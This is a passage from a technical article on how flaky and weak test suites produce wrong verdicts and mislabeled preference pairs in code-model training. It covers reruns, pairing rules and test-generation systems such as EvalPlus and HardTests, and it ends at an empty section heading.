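A program usually has to pass every test, so each flaky test adds a way for a correct program to fail. Suppose a suite has $n$ tests and each one fails a correct program by chance with probability $q$. If these failures are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is

$$
1-(1-q)^n .
$$

If a correct program is run on 100 tests that each fail independently in 0.1 percent of runs, the probability that at least one fails is $1-0.999^{100}$, or 9.5 percent. At the same rate, a correct program would fail in 0.3 percent of runs on MBPP, which averages about three tests per problem, and in 10 percent on MBPP+, which has about 105 and catches more wrong programs.

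The 0.1 percent rate is only an example, and a test that compares two whole numbers in a simple function may never fail by chance. Flaky tests also tend to fail together. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) analysed 810 flaky tests from 22 projects and found that 606 (75 percent) belonged to clusters that tended to fail in the same runs, with an average of 13.5 tests per cluster.

A correct program is less likely to fail the suite when flaky tests fail together. If the 100 tests formed ten groups of ten and each group always failed together, a correct program would fail about 1 percent of runs instead of 9.5 percent. If all 100 failed together, it would fail 0.1 percent. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026) notes that earlier research identified network problems as a common cause of joint failures. Repairing one such problem can fix many tests.

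### Three ways to use a rerun

A pipeline can run each program several times and combine the results. The simplest rule accepts a program as soon as it passes once. Software companies commonly use this rule to stop flaky tests from blocking a release. A majority vote accepts a program that passes at least two of three runs. A third rule keeps only programs that give the same result every time.

The table compares these rules for two programs. One is correct but fails 9.5 percent of runs, as in the example with 100 tests. The other has a bug that depends on timing, so it passes 30 percent of runs. The figures assume that the three runs are independent.

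| Rule | Correct program, passes 90.5% of runs | Wrong program, passes 30% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 90.5% accepted | 30.0% accepted |
| Any pass in three runs | 99.9% accepted | 65.7% accepted |
| Majority of three runs | 97.5% accepted | 21.6% accepted |
| Same result three times | 74.1% accepted, 0.1% rejected, 25.8% discarded | 2.7% accepted, 34.3% rejected, 63.0% discarded |

Accepting a program that passes any of three runs almost eliminates the false failures, but it more than doubles the chance that the unreliable program passes, from 30 percent on a single run to 65.7 percent. That program fails all three runs with probability $0.7^3$, or 34.3 percent. Gruber and colleagues raise the same objection, since a real bug in the program may cause a flaky result.

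The majority vote improves both columns and is a reasonable choice when programs are scarce. Discarding programs with mixed results gives the cleanest labels. Unlike a company deciding whether to release a particular program, a training pipeline can usually do without the discarded programs, because a model can easily generate more.

Discarding a whole problem whenever one of its programs gives mixed results removes far more data than discarding only that program. With eight programs per problem, each with a 25.8 percent chance of mixed results, only 9 percent of problems would remain. Dropping the problem makes sense if the reference solution gives mixed results, because the tests or the environment are then probably at fault. If the reference is stable and one program varies, the cause is more likely in that program, and the pipeline can keep the others.

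### Why load makes reruns less useful

Reruns within the same minute are not independent, because they share the same machine load. Suppose a machine is overloaded 5 percent of the time, and a correct program times out in 90 percent of runs under overload and never otherwise. A single run fails with probability 4.5 percent. If runs were independent, three in a row would fail with probability $0.045^3$, about 0.009 percent. Under a shared load, the probability is $0.05\times0.9^3$, or 3.6 percent. The reruns remove only a fifth of the errors, and in the remaining cases the correct program appears to fail consistently.

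Gruber and colleagues found that infrastructure failures often came in batches, with every run on one machine failing within a short period. They had divided the 200 runs for each test order into ten groups of 20, with several hours between groups and different machines for different groups. They counted a test as an infrastructure failure if its result changed only between groups, which 20 runs from a single group could not have shown.

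Reruns are more informative when they take place on different machines and some time apart. Anthropic also recommends spreading benchmark runs for evaluation across several times of day and several days. Its engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the service that runs the model, though they did not measure the effect formally.

### Filters and retries in training pipelines

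In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) check tasks for chance failures before training begins. Their method saves the state of a coding agent's sandbox, tries a different action from that point and compares the final test results. A chance failure would look like an effect of the action, so they need tasks whose tests give consistent results. For each candidate task, they run the reference solution three times in separate sandboxes, with different random seeds and a shuffled test order. They keep the task only if all three runs give identical results.

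This filter removed 166 of the candidate tasks from SWE-Gym (6.8 percent) and 9.4 percent of those from SWE-rebench, another collection of repository tasks. Most of the discarded SWE-Gym tasks had tests that depended on the order of items in a set, on random hash values or on an unstated time zone.

Changing the seeds and the order exposes such problems much faster than repeating an identical run, but three runs will still miss most rare failures. If the reference solution fails 10 percent of the time, the filter has a 27 percent chance of detecting the problem. If it fails 1 percent of the time, the chance is 3 percent. Gruber and colleagues estimated that it would take 170 runs on average to be 95 percent sure that a passing test is not flaky. Because the filter runs only the reference solution, it also can't detect random behaviour in programs the model writes later.

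Li and colleagues deal with the network separately. A frozen copy of the package index supplies the same version of every package throughout training. For the few tasks whose tests contact a website, the system records the replies the reference solution receives and replays them in later runs. If a request doesn't match a recorded one, the system reports an error and excludes the task. The order in which the file system lists files still varies somewhat, and Li and colleagues accept this as noise.

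Screening test code for flakiness without running it doesn't work well, though it would use fewer resources than running the tests. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the code of known flaky and stable tests. The best combination of model and prompt was only slightly better than random guessing. They also inspected 50 flaky tests themselves and found that the cause often lies in code that the test calls, which neither a person nor a model can see from the test alone.

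The sandbox service can also fail during training. Wang and colleagues check its health every 30 seconds and restart it if they find a problem. After a failed execution, the pipeline waits 60 seconds and tries again, up to a total of five attempts. The wait gives a temporary overload time to pass.

If there is still no response, the affected programs receive a reward of zero. *Code-A1* uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online method that scores each new program against others for the same problem. When a whole group receives zero, no program is better or worse than the average, so the group has no effect on training. But if the sandbox lost only one program out of eight while others passed, that program would count as worse than the rest. In a pipeline that builds preference pairs, the same zero could put a correct program on the rejected side.

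*SkelDPO* runs every program 50 times, and Yu and Lyu record both the outcome and the running time. Their stability test requires only that the standard deviation of the running time be below 1 percent of the average, so a program could count as stable even if its outcome varied between runs.

None of these papers reports what share of preference labels a rerun would change. The closest figure is the 6.8 percent in SWE-Gym, but that is the share of tasks, not labels, on which the reference solution gave varying results. The two shares may differ because a task with one rarely failing test may produce hardly any wrong labels, while an overloaded machine may cause a wrong label even on a stable task. Records like Yu and Lyu's, with 50 outcomes per program, could be used to estimate the share of labels that would change.

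### One unlucky run in stored data

DPO and KTO normally train on stored data, where each program keeps the verdict it received when the pipeline built the dataset. If the correct program that fails 9.5 percent of runs happens to fail then, it counts as a failure in every pass through the data. Gee and colleagues made 30 passes through theirs, drawing new pairs each time but keeping the original verdicts. Anyone else who trains on the dataset also gets the wrong verdict.

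In online training, the model writes new programs as it learns, and each one gets a new verdict from the tests. If the model wrote the same correct program 30 times, the tests would fail it about three times, so most updates would still push the model the right way. On average, 9.5 percent of verdicts are wrong in both online training and stored data, but stored data concentrates the errors on particular programs, which then have the wrong label every time they are used.

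New test results don't help when the cause of the errors persists. An overload that lasts an hour can affect the results for every program the model writes in that time, and a faulty assertion rejects the same correct solution throughout training.

A practical advantage of stored data is that a pipeline can check it before training begins. The pipeline can run each program again on another machine the next day and remove any program whose verdict changed. It needs to do these extra runs only once, however many times the model later trains on the data. An online method needs extra runs for every new program, which is one reason to filter the tasks beforehand, as Li and colleagues do.

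## How wrong verdicts turn into wrong pairs

A preference pair combines two verdicts, so the share of wrong pairs differs from the share of wrong verdicts. Three numbers are enough for a first estimate of how many pairs are wrong and in what way.

### From verdicts to pairs

Suppose a model writes many programs for one problem. Let

- $q$ be the share of these programs that are correct (not the $q$ in the formula for flaky tests),
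- $a$ be the chance that a wrong program passes,
- $b$ be the chance that a correct program fails.

The programs that pass are a mixture of correct ones, which make up $q(1-b)$ of all programs, and wrong ones, which make up $(1-q)a$. The share of passing programs that are correct is therefore

$$
u=\frac{q(1-b)}{q(1-b)+(1-q)a},
$$

and the share of failing programs that are wrong is

$$
v=\frac{(1-q)(1-a)}{(1-q)(1-a)+qb}.
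$$

For example, take 1,000 programs with the invented rates $q=0.3$, $a=0.2$ and $b=0.05$. Of the 300 correct programs, 285 pass and 15 fail. Of the 700 wrong ones, 140 pass and 560 fail. So 285 of the 425 passing programs are correct ($u$ = 67.1 percent), and 560 of the 575 failing programs are wrong ($v$ = 97.4 percent).

If the pipeline picks one passing and one failing program at random, multiplying these shares gives the frequency of each type of pair. The table also shows a harder and an easier problem with the same $a$ and $b$.

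| Type of pair | Share | Hard, $q=0.05$ | Medium, $q=0.3$ | Easy, $q=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct over wrong | $uv$ | 19.9% | 65.3% | 76.0% |
| Tied, both wrong | $(1-u)v$ | 79.7% | 32.1% | 4.0% |
| Tied, both correct | $u(1-v)$ | 0.1% | 1.7% | 19.0% |
| Reversed | $(1-u)(1-v)$ | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

On the medium problem, about a third of the pairs are tied and fewer than one in a hundred is reversed. A weak suite lets many wrong programs pass but rejects few correct ones, so the chosen program is often wrong and the rejected one is rarely correct. Ties also far outnumbered reversals when Liu and colleagues checked their pairs with separate tests. Swapping the labels would correct a reversed pair but not a tied one, for which neither order is right.

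Reversed pairs become common only when both error rates are high. Suppose the tests also require an exact error message that half of the correct programs don't use, which raises $b$ to 0.5. On the medium problem, the reversed share rises from 0.9 to 10.2 percent, and only 41 percent of pairs rank a correct program above a wrong one.

### Why hard problems suffer most

The same suite gives much worse labels on hard problems. With $q=0.05$, only 20 percent of passing programs are correct, because a fifth of the wrong programs pass and they outnumber the correct ones. At these error rates, most passing programs are wrong whenever the model solves the problem less than about 17 percent of the time.

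Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, estimated such rates for Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, on HumanEval. They took programs that passed HumanEval's own tests, ran them on the larger HumanEval+ suite, and counted a program as correct if it passed both. About a quarter of the wrong programs passed the original tests. The model's success rate was 87 percent on easy tasks, those it solved at least half the time, and 13 percent on the remaining hard tasks. With these values in the formula, 96 percent of passing programs are correct on the easy tasks but only 37 percent on the hard ones. The calculation sets the false failure rate to zero because the researchers excluded tasks where the original tests rejected a program that the larger suite accepted.

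The model's capability matters in the same way. Across models from several families, Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of weaker models' passing programs failed the added tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicates this relationship on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests, a collection of programming contest problems. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well. The formula offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the effect. A weaker model has a lower $q$, so a larger share of its passing programs is wrong even if its bugs are no harder to catch.

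A weak suite also creates pairs from problems that should produce none. If a model can't solve a problem, a perfect suite fails every program and the problem drops out. But if each wrong program passes independently with probability $a=0.2$, at least one of eight passes 83 percent of the time, and the problem contributes a pair in which both programs are wrong. Sampling until something passes makes this more likely. Stroebl and colleagues found that false positives became more common as the number of attempts grew, because the easy tasks had already produced a passing program and mostly hard ones remained.

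Whether it helps more to reduce $a$ or $b$ therefore depends on the problem's difficulty. On the medium problem, halving $a$ raises the share of correctly ordered pairs from 65 to 78 percent, while halving $b$ raises it only to 67 percent. On the easy problem, the share rises from 76 to 80 percent when $a$ is halved and to 85 percent when $b$ is halved. Halving $b$ helps more there because most programs are correct, so even a low rate of false failures puts many correct programs among the rejected ones.

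### When wrong programs share a bug

The calculation so far treats every wrong program as having its own independent chance of passing. But unless a test is flaky, a program with a given bug either always passes or always fails. The rate $a$ is the share of wrong programs whose bugs the tests miss, and it varies greatly between problems. MBPP's false positives, for instance, came mostly from a minority of its tasks.

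In an extreme case, all wrong programs for a problem share one bug, which the tests miss in a fifth of the problems and always catch in the rest. The average of $a$ is still 0.2, and $q=0.3$ and $b=0.05$ as before. A pipeline that draws eight programs per problem and makes one pair wherever it can would order 95.0 percent of its pairs correctly, compared with 65.3 percent before.

Pairs with two wrong programs disappear in this example, because such a pair needs one bug that the tests miss and another that they catch. When the tests miss the shared bug, usually all eight programs pass and the problem yields no pair. If one fails, it must be a correct program that the tests rejected, and the chosen program is probably wrong, so the share of reversed pairs rises from 0.9 to 2.1 percent. Pipelines with the same average error rates can therefore produce data of very different quality.

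*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examines groups of eight programs written for the same MBPP task during training. For one small model, in 11.9 percent of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the added tests. The figures for two other small models were 13.7 and 13.9 percent. If a preference pair from such a group uses a passing program as the chosen one, that program will fail the added tests.

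These groups were concentrated on the leakiest tasks, where every passing program in the initial audit had failed the added tests. On these tasks, 76.8 percent of groups contained both passes and failures, so the original tests still caught some bugs. But only 14.9 percent of those mixed groups included a program that passed both the original and the added tests, compared with 98.8 percent on tasks with no measured leak. In most pairs from the leakiest tasks, the chosen program would therefore fail the added tests.

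Some programs that pass the original tests but fail a larger suite may be correct. A faulty added test can make every program for a task look wrong, so Stroebl and colleagues excluded 28 MBPP tasks on which every passing program from every model failed the larger suite. They traced most of these cases to a fault in how the suite compared very large numbers.

Sampling more programs from the same model doesn't remove a shared bug. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports that on 9 of 11 tasks with persistent false positives, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. Deleting duplicate programs doesn't help much either. On the task with the largest group of these false positives, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different from one another.

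Shared bugs also make it risky to take many pairs from one problem. If the tests miss a common bug, ten pairs from that problem may all repeat the same mistake, while ten pairs from ten problems depend on ten different test suites. Nechnech and colleagues reduce this risk by taking at most one passing and one failing program per problem, though this also uses fewer of the good pairs.

### What a tied pair teaches

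What a model learns from a tied pair depends on how the two programs differ.

When both programs are correct, chance alone may decide which one is rejected. If a test failed because the machine was busy, either program could as easily have been rejected, and the effects should largely cancel over many such pairs. A strict test that accepts only one wording of an error message has a more consistent effect, because every pair that depends on it favours that wording. The model may then score better on tests written in the same way without getting better at solving the problem.

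When both programs in a pair are wrong, training favours the bug that the tests missed over the one they caught. It also favours any other features of the chosen program, such as its length and style. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that false positives were 24 to 29 tokens longer than correct passing programs in the two models it checked (a token is a word or part of a word). Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow style rules on naming, comments and line length, and false positives broke each of these rules more often than correct programs did. False positives therefore bring poorer style as well as bugs into the chosen side. Neither comparison includes rejected programs, so they don't show whether the pairs favour long or untidy code.

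A pair of wrong programs can still be useful if the chosen one is closer to correct. In the MBPP problem of removing the first and last occurrences of a character, program B deletes the first two occurrences and program D deletes only the first. B is right whenever the character occurs at most twice, while D is wrong when it occurs twice, so preferring B to D moves the model toward code that works on more inputs. But B never looks for the last occurrence, so the model doesn't learn the step it needs to solve the whole problem.

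*Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested training on pairs of wrong answers with seven models and eight datasets. Language models estimated which answer in each pair was less wrong, and their estimates were up to 20.9 percent better than random guessing. Models trained on the resulting pairs gave answers that were less wrong and sometimes correct.

Those pairs were deliberately ordered by how wrong the answers were. A test suite orders programs by whether they pass. This is a reasonable substitute when the passing program handles all the ordinary cases and the failing one does not, but a poor one when both programs have equally serious bugs and the tests happen to cover only one program's bug. Such a tied pair is also less useful on problems the model can sometimes solve, because a correct program was available and would have been better as the chosen example.

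### Choosing which programs to pair

The simplest way to guard against bad pairs is to be selective about which programs to compare. *Code-Optimise* and *PLUM* pair a program that passes every test with a program that fails at least one, so a single faulty or flaky test can make a correct program the rejected one.

Requiring a minimum gap in the pass rate, the share of tests that a program passes, gives some protection. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, used this rule to build data for a reward model, which is a separate model that scores programs. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 20 tests for each question, and after filtering an average of about 16 remained. Zeng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write 16 programs per question and accepted a pair only if it met three conditions:

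- the chosen program passed more than 80 percent of the tests,
- its pass rate was more than 40 percentage points above the rejected program's,
- the rejected program passed at least one test.

The gap is there because a small difference in pass rate may not mean that one program is more accurate. The last condition excludes programs that passed no tests, because many of these had only a small syntax error or were missing a Python package.

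With 16 tests, a chosen program must pass at least 13, and a rejected program can pass at most 9. A correct program that fails one faulty test still passes 15, so it can be chosen and can't be rejected. But the same tolerance applies to programs with rare bugs. If one of the 16 tests for the `to_base` function uses zero as the input, the faulty version fails only that test and can also be chosen. Under the stricter rule, it could only be rejected, and the model might learn from it to handle zero. Under the gap rule, a model therefore mostly learns to avoid serious failures.

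The thresholds also need a fairly large test suite. MBPP typically has only three tests per problem, so a chosen program must pass all three and a rejected program must pass exactly one. Of the four programs for the character-removal problem, A and B pass all three tests and C and D pass none, so the rule produces no pairs from them. This avoids the reversed pair of B over C but also loses the correct pair of A over D.

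Zeng and colleagues obtained 307,509 pairs from 46,618 questions. They report that these are 37.34 percent of their questions, but their table lists 87,149 questions after filtering, which would make the share 53 percent. Their ablation experiments, which change one part of the method at a time, cover the test filter and the underlying model but not the thresholds in the gap rule, so the gain from that rule is unknown.

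A pipeline can also drop pairs whose scores are nearly equal, without requiring a high score for the chosen program. *CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with a score that weights tests by how trustworthy they appear. Liu and colleagues instead pair the program that passes the most tests with the one that passes the fewest, with some extra conditions.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of pairing programs by training DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, a small code model, on the pairs each one produced. A larger model had written 15 programs and 15 tests for each problem, so some of the tests were probably wrong. Each score is the percentage of problems the trained model solved.

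| Training pairs | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 31.5 | 28.7 | 57.4 | 48.6 |
| Passes all tests over fails any | 34.8 | 29.9 | 57.4 | 48.8 |
| Most tests passed over fewest | 37.2 | 31.1 | 58.4 | 50.4 |
| Two programs at random | 21.3 | 18.3 | 48.9 | 38.4 |

Pairing the best program with the worst did slightly better than requiring a perfect score, but the difference on HumanEval was only about four problems out of 164. Random pairs, which put the wrong program first as often as the correct one, made the model much worse than no preference training. The training also included a term that made the model imitate the chosen program, so part of the damage may come from copying bad code.

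The rules differ most in how they treat hard problems:

| Rule | What it discards | Effect on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests over fails any | Problems where every program passes or every program fails | They drop out unless some program passes everything, and that program may be wrong |
| Minimum gap, as in *ACECODER* | Programs with middling scores or no passes, and nearly half of the questions | They drop out unless some program passes more than 80 percent of the tests |
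| No nearly equal scores | Problems where all programs score about the same | They drop out when all programs do equally badly |
| Most tests passed over fewest | All but two programs per problem | They stay in as long as scores differ, often with a wrong program as the chosen one |

The stricter rules remove the most problems when the model is weak. *Code-Optimise* lost just over half of its problems with the smallest model but about a third with the largest. Removing hard problems improves the labels, since those problems have the highest share of chosen programs that are wrong, but it also removes the problems the model has most to learn from.

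Pairing the best program with the worst keeps more of these problems but makes many comparisons too easy. The program that passes the fewest tests often has an obvious fault, so comparing it with a nearly correct program teaches the model little about subtle bugs. Pairing the best program with one that narrowly fails would teach more, but a single faulty test could then reverse their order.

All of these rules use results from the pipeline's existing tests, so none of them can exclude a program whose only bug those tests never reach.

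## Adding tests to catch wrong programs

A pairing rule can only use the tests that a problem already has. Program B deletes the first two occurrences of a character instead of the first and the last, so catching it requires a new test such as deleting `a` from `"banana"`, where `a` occurs three times. A computer can generate many such inputs, but it is harder to establish the right output for each one and whether the problem allows the input.

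### EvalPlus

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, introduced EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to existing benchmarks. They applied it to the 164 problems of HumanEval and raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1.

EvalPlus starts by prompting ChatGPT for seed inputs. Each prompt contains the reference solution, a few of the existing inputs and an instruction to propose difficult ones. Three prompts yield about 30 seeds per problem. A language model is useful here because it can follow rules that random generation would rarely satisfy, such as requiring a string to be a palindrome.

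Asking the model for hundreds of inputs would be slow and expensive, so a simple program generates more by mutating the seeds, which means making small random changes to them. The mutation is "type-aware" because the change depends on the kind of data. A whole number goes up or down by one, a string loses or repeats a piece, and a list loses, repeats or gains an item. The program might turn `[6, 8, 1]` into `[6, 8, 1, 1]` or `[6, 9, 1]`. Each valid new input joins the pool and can be mutated again. EvalPlus aims to add 1,000 inputs per problem within an hour.

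Some mutated inputs break the rules of the problem, so Liu and colleagues wrote input contracts for 83 of the problems. A contract is a line of code, such as `assert n > 0`, that stops the program if the input is not allowed. EvalPlus discards any input that violates a contract. A contract can exclude tests like the MBPP+ one that passed `1000000.0` to a function for whole numbers.

EvalPlus runs the reference solution on the new input to get the expected output, then compares it with the candidate's output. This works only if the reference is right, and Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases and three were too slow. One that was meant to check dates rejected December 31 because it was missing a pair of brackets. Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them.

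The added tests caught a bug in ChatGPT's solution to a problem that asks for the common elements of two lists in sorted order. The program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The result happened to come out sorted on HumanEval's own inputs, but not when both lists were `[6, 8, 1]`.

The added tests lowered the scores of almost all 26 models. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent, because 20 of the 145 problems it had apparently solved no longer counted as solved. The original tests had overstated some models' scores more than others. ChatGPT fell from 73.2 to 63.4 percent, while Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, fell only from 71.3 to 67.1 percent and so overtook it.

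Most of the 764 tests were redundant. Liu and colleagues selected about 16 per problem that together ran the same branches and caught the same artificial bugs and the same wrong programs by other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0 percent on this small suite. It scored 86.0 percent, close to its original result, when they selected tests by branch coverage alone, and 78.7 percent when they selected tests only by which wrong programs the tests caught. Real wrong programs were therefore a much better guide for selecting tests than coverage. A smaller suite also gives flaky tests fewer chances to reject a correct program.

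### Generators, validators and checkers

Programming contest problems often put strict conditions on their inputs. For example, a scheduling problem may require that no task dep
end on itself through a chain of others. Adding one random dependency to a test input can violate that condition and leave the input with no correct answer.

The CodeContests collection includes tests made by mutating the original inputs without enforcing such conditions. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimates that these added tests and some filtering cut the false positive rate from 62 to 4 percent. However, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that some mutated inputs violate the problem description, for instance by using zero where a positive number is required. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked all 1.18 million generated tests and found that only 67.1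 percent were valid.

On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems that Wang and colleagues examined, the tests rejected at least 90 percent of the wrong submissions but accepted no more than 10 percent of the correct ones. This happened partly because some tests were invalid, and partly because CodeContests compared outputs with a single stored answer even when a problem had several valid ones.

For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues replaced the tests with three kinds of program, written by a language model for each problem:

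- A generator produces inputs. The model also supplies about 20 commands that set the size and type of input, from small cases to large ones that slow programs can't finish. The same command always produces the same test, so the suite doesn't change between runs.
- A validator reads an input and reports any rule it breaks. The model revises the generator until every input passes.
- A checker decides whether an output is acceptable. In the scheduling problem, it confirms that the proposed order respects every dependency, whatever order the reference solution chose. About a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, have more than one valid answer.

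A known correct solution supplies the expected outputs. The worked examples in the problem statement test the validator and the checker, since a validator that rejects an official example must be wrong. But the examples can't show that the validator has missed a rule, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a few invalid tests remain for this reason. When the checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers.

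He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, used a similar system, with more emphasis on difficult inputs, to build HardTests, a collection of 26,600 problems. GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly, then writes programs that generate random ones. If the possible answers fall into categories such as yes and no, it writes a separate generator for each category, because random inputs might nearly always have the same answer. Finally, it describes several flawed solutions and writes generators for inputs that would make them fail.

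In one of the paper's examples, a program must add up the distances from every node in a tree to the root. A naive program that walks each path separately is fast on a random tree, whose paths are short. On a tree that forms one long chain, its running time grows with the square of the number of nodes, and it times out. Random tests would rarely include such a chain.

HardTests takes its expected outputs from up to eight human-written solutions. It uses the outputs that two solutions agree on only if they agree on more than 90 percent of the inputs. This protects against one faulty reference solution, but not against two that share a mistake.

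### Measuring the tests on known programs

Contest sites hold large archives of submissions with official verdicts, so researchers can run programs of known correctness against new tests. They usually report the true positive rate, which is the share of correct programs that pass, and the true negative rate, which is the share of wrong programs that fail. In the notation used earlier for preference pairs, these are $1-b$ and $1-a$.

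Wang and colleagues tested CodeContests+ on 1.72 million submissions, which took more than 300 million program runs. Both rates were at least 90 percent on almost twice as many problems with the new tests, which averaged 98 per problem, as with the original tests, which averaged 101. Even with 25 new tests per problem, the number of such problems was over 80 percent higher than with the original tests. Valid inputs and suitable checkers therefore mattered more than the number of tests.

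He and colleagues report precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, instead of a true negative rate. Precision is the quantity $u$ from the pair calculation, and it depends on the share of all tested programs that are correct. They measured it on programs written by language models for 1,253 problems and on human submissions for 800. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and for people, averaged over four difficulty levels.

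| Tests | Model: passing programs that are correct | Model: correct programs that pass | People: passing programs that are correct | People: correct programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly | 42.4% | 92.3% | 62.7% | 94.2% |
| With random and per-category inputs added | 64.7% | 92.0% | 76.8% | 93.2% |
| With inputs aimed at flawed solutions added (the full HardTests suite) | 79.2% | 91.7% | 79.1% | 93.0% |
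| TACO's existing tests | 61.0% | 79.0% | 81.5% | 80.8% |

For the model's programs, the added tests raised precision by 37 points and reduced the acceptance rate for correct programs by only 0.6 points. Tests can catch more bugs without rejecting many more correct programs, provided that their inputs are valid and their expected outputs are right. On human submissions, TACO's tests had slightly higher precision than HardTests, but they failed 19 percent of the correct submissions, compared with 7 percent for HardTests.

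The gains were largest on the hardest problems, where precision for the model's programs rose from 18 percent with TACO's tests to 56 percent with HardTests. Even with HardTests, nearly half of the programs that passed on those problems were wrong. Part of the improvement comes from large inputs that catch slow programs. Of the wrong programs written by the three models tested, 30.0 percent failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9 percent of wrong human submissions.

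Several other projects report both rates. In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) run each test suite on known correct and incorrect solutions, then show a language model the suite's mistakes so that it can revise the test generator. *AutoCode* (2025) compares its verdicts with the official ones on 7,538 problems. *AetherCode* (2025) combines generated tests with tests selected by experts.

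| Tests | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| HardTests | 92–96% for three models, 93% for people | not reported |
| CodeContests-O | 89.4% | 90.9% |
| *Klear-CodeTest* | 91.4% | 87.8% |
| *AutoCode* | 85.9% | 96.3% |
| *AetherCode* | 100% | 100% |

These rates come from different problems and programs, so they don't support a ranking. The perfect result for *AetherCode* applies to the solutions that its creators collected. Cai and colleagues evaluated their tests on the entire pool of solutions, including those that had guided the revisions. A new model may make mistakes that neither collection contains.

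Valid tests can also produce a low true positive rate. *CodeHacker* (2026) notes that a new test that rejects an officially accepted solution may have found a bug that the original judges missed. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) faced the same ambiguity in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* when they added 430,215 correctness tests to CodeContests problems. A new failure could mean that the test was invalid, the solution was mislabeled or the problem was unsuitable.

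They dealt with it by filtering tests, solutions and problems, which they describe as "trading recall for cleaner labels". They kept only tests on which human solutions agreed, removed tests that caused too many timeouts or crashes, and dropped solutions whose labels contradicted the test results. They also dropped problems with few correct solutions or many false positives. This left 2,723 of the 12,275 problems.

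### When a stricter suite makes labels worse

AutoCode's tests pass only 3.7 percent of wrong programs, but they fail 14.1 percent of correct ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model solves the problem. The next table compares AutoCode's tests with the hypothetical test suite from the earlier pair calculation, which passed 20 percent of wrong programs and failed 5 percent of correct ones. The table is based on the assumption that each suite's rates stay the same at every level of difficulty.

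| Share of programs that are correct | Pairs with correct over wrong, earlier suite | Pairs with correct over wrong, AutoCode's rates | Pairs with both correct, AutoCode's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.9% | 54.6% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 65.3% | 85.5% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 62.4% | 36.5% |

The stricter suite greatly improves the data on hard problems, where most of the passing programs had been wrong. It makes the data worse on the easy problem, where most programs are correct. The 14.1 percent rejection rate there puts many correct programs on the rejected side, and over a third of the pairs compare two correct programs. A pipeline could use a strict suite on problems that the model rarely solves and a more lenient one elsewhere. It could also rerun or review failures on easy problems before labeling those programs wrong.

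### Two conditions for every new test

Repository tasks rarely come with thousands of submissions known to be correct or incorrect. Rajan instead tried each new test on two patches, the reference fix and a known wrong patch. A useful test passes on the reference fix and fails on the wrong patch.

For the character-removal problem, a test that expects `"bnan"` from `"banana"` meets both conditions, because program A returns that string and program B returns `"bnna"`. A test on `"PHP"` meets only the first, since both programs pass it. If the test's author makes the same mistake as B and writes `"bnna"` as the expected answer, B passes the test and A fails it, even though A is correct.

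The first condition matters a great deal because 61.9 percent of the tests that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for Rajan failed on the reference fix. Tests for contest problems were correct more often in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), where a model's expected output matched the reference solution on 75.6 percent of tests for APPS problems and 70.8 percent for CodeContests. Contest tests are probably easier to write because they need only an input and an output. A repository test also needs the right imports and setup, and some knowledge of the project's conventions.

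A language model can misjudge the second condition when it reads the test and the wrong patch. Rajan had a model make this judgment for tests that had gone through the reference check. In 42 cases that could be checked by running the test, the model claimed that the test would catch its target, and 16 of those claims were wrong. In all 16, the test passed on both the reference fix and the wrong patch. Adding such a test would not change the wrong patch's label, and the suite would take longer to run.

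The judge did worse without the reference check. It rated seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Running a test on two patches is simple, so there is little reason to rely on a model's judgment of the result.

Rajan later applied both conditions to the SWE-smith training records, where a second pass had raised the number of fixes judged wrong from 60 to 324. For 290 of these (89.5 percent), a model could write a test that the reference fix passed and the wrong fix failed. All nine wrong fixes from Open-SWE-Traces also received such a test. Only models had judged these fixes to be wrong, so some of the new tests may require a detail of the reference fix that the issue doesn't specify.

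A test written for one wrong patch can reject others too. On DeepSWE, another benchmark of repository tasks, Rajan found 12 wrong patches across eight tasks and wrote tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 31 of the 437 passing patches for those tasks. Nobody has reviewed the 19 additional patches, which may contain the same mistakes or may be correct and rejected because the tests are too strict.

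The two conditions don't distinguish these cases because they involve only one correct program. It would help to add a third condition, that other correct programs with different designs also pass. Contest archives contain many such programs. For repository tasks, a pipeline could use patches like the "witnesses" from the SWE-Gym audit, which do what the issue asks but differently from the reference fix.

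### What happens to the pairs

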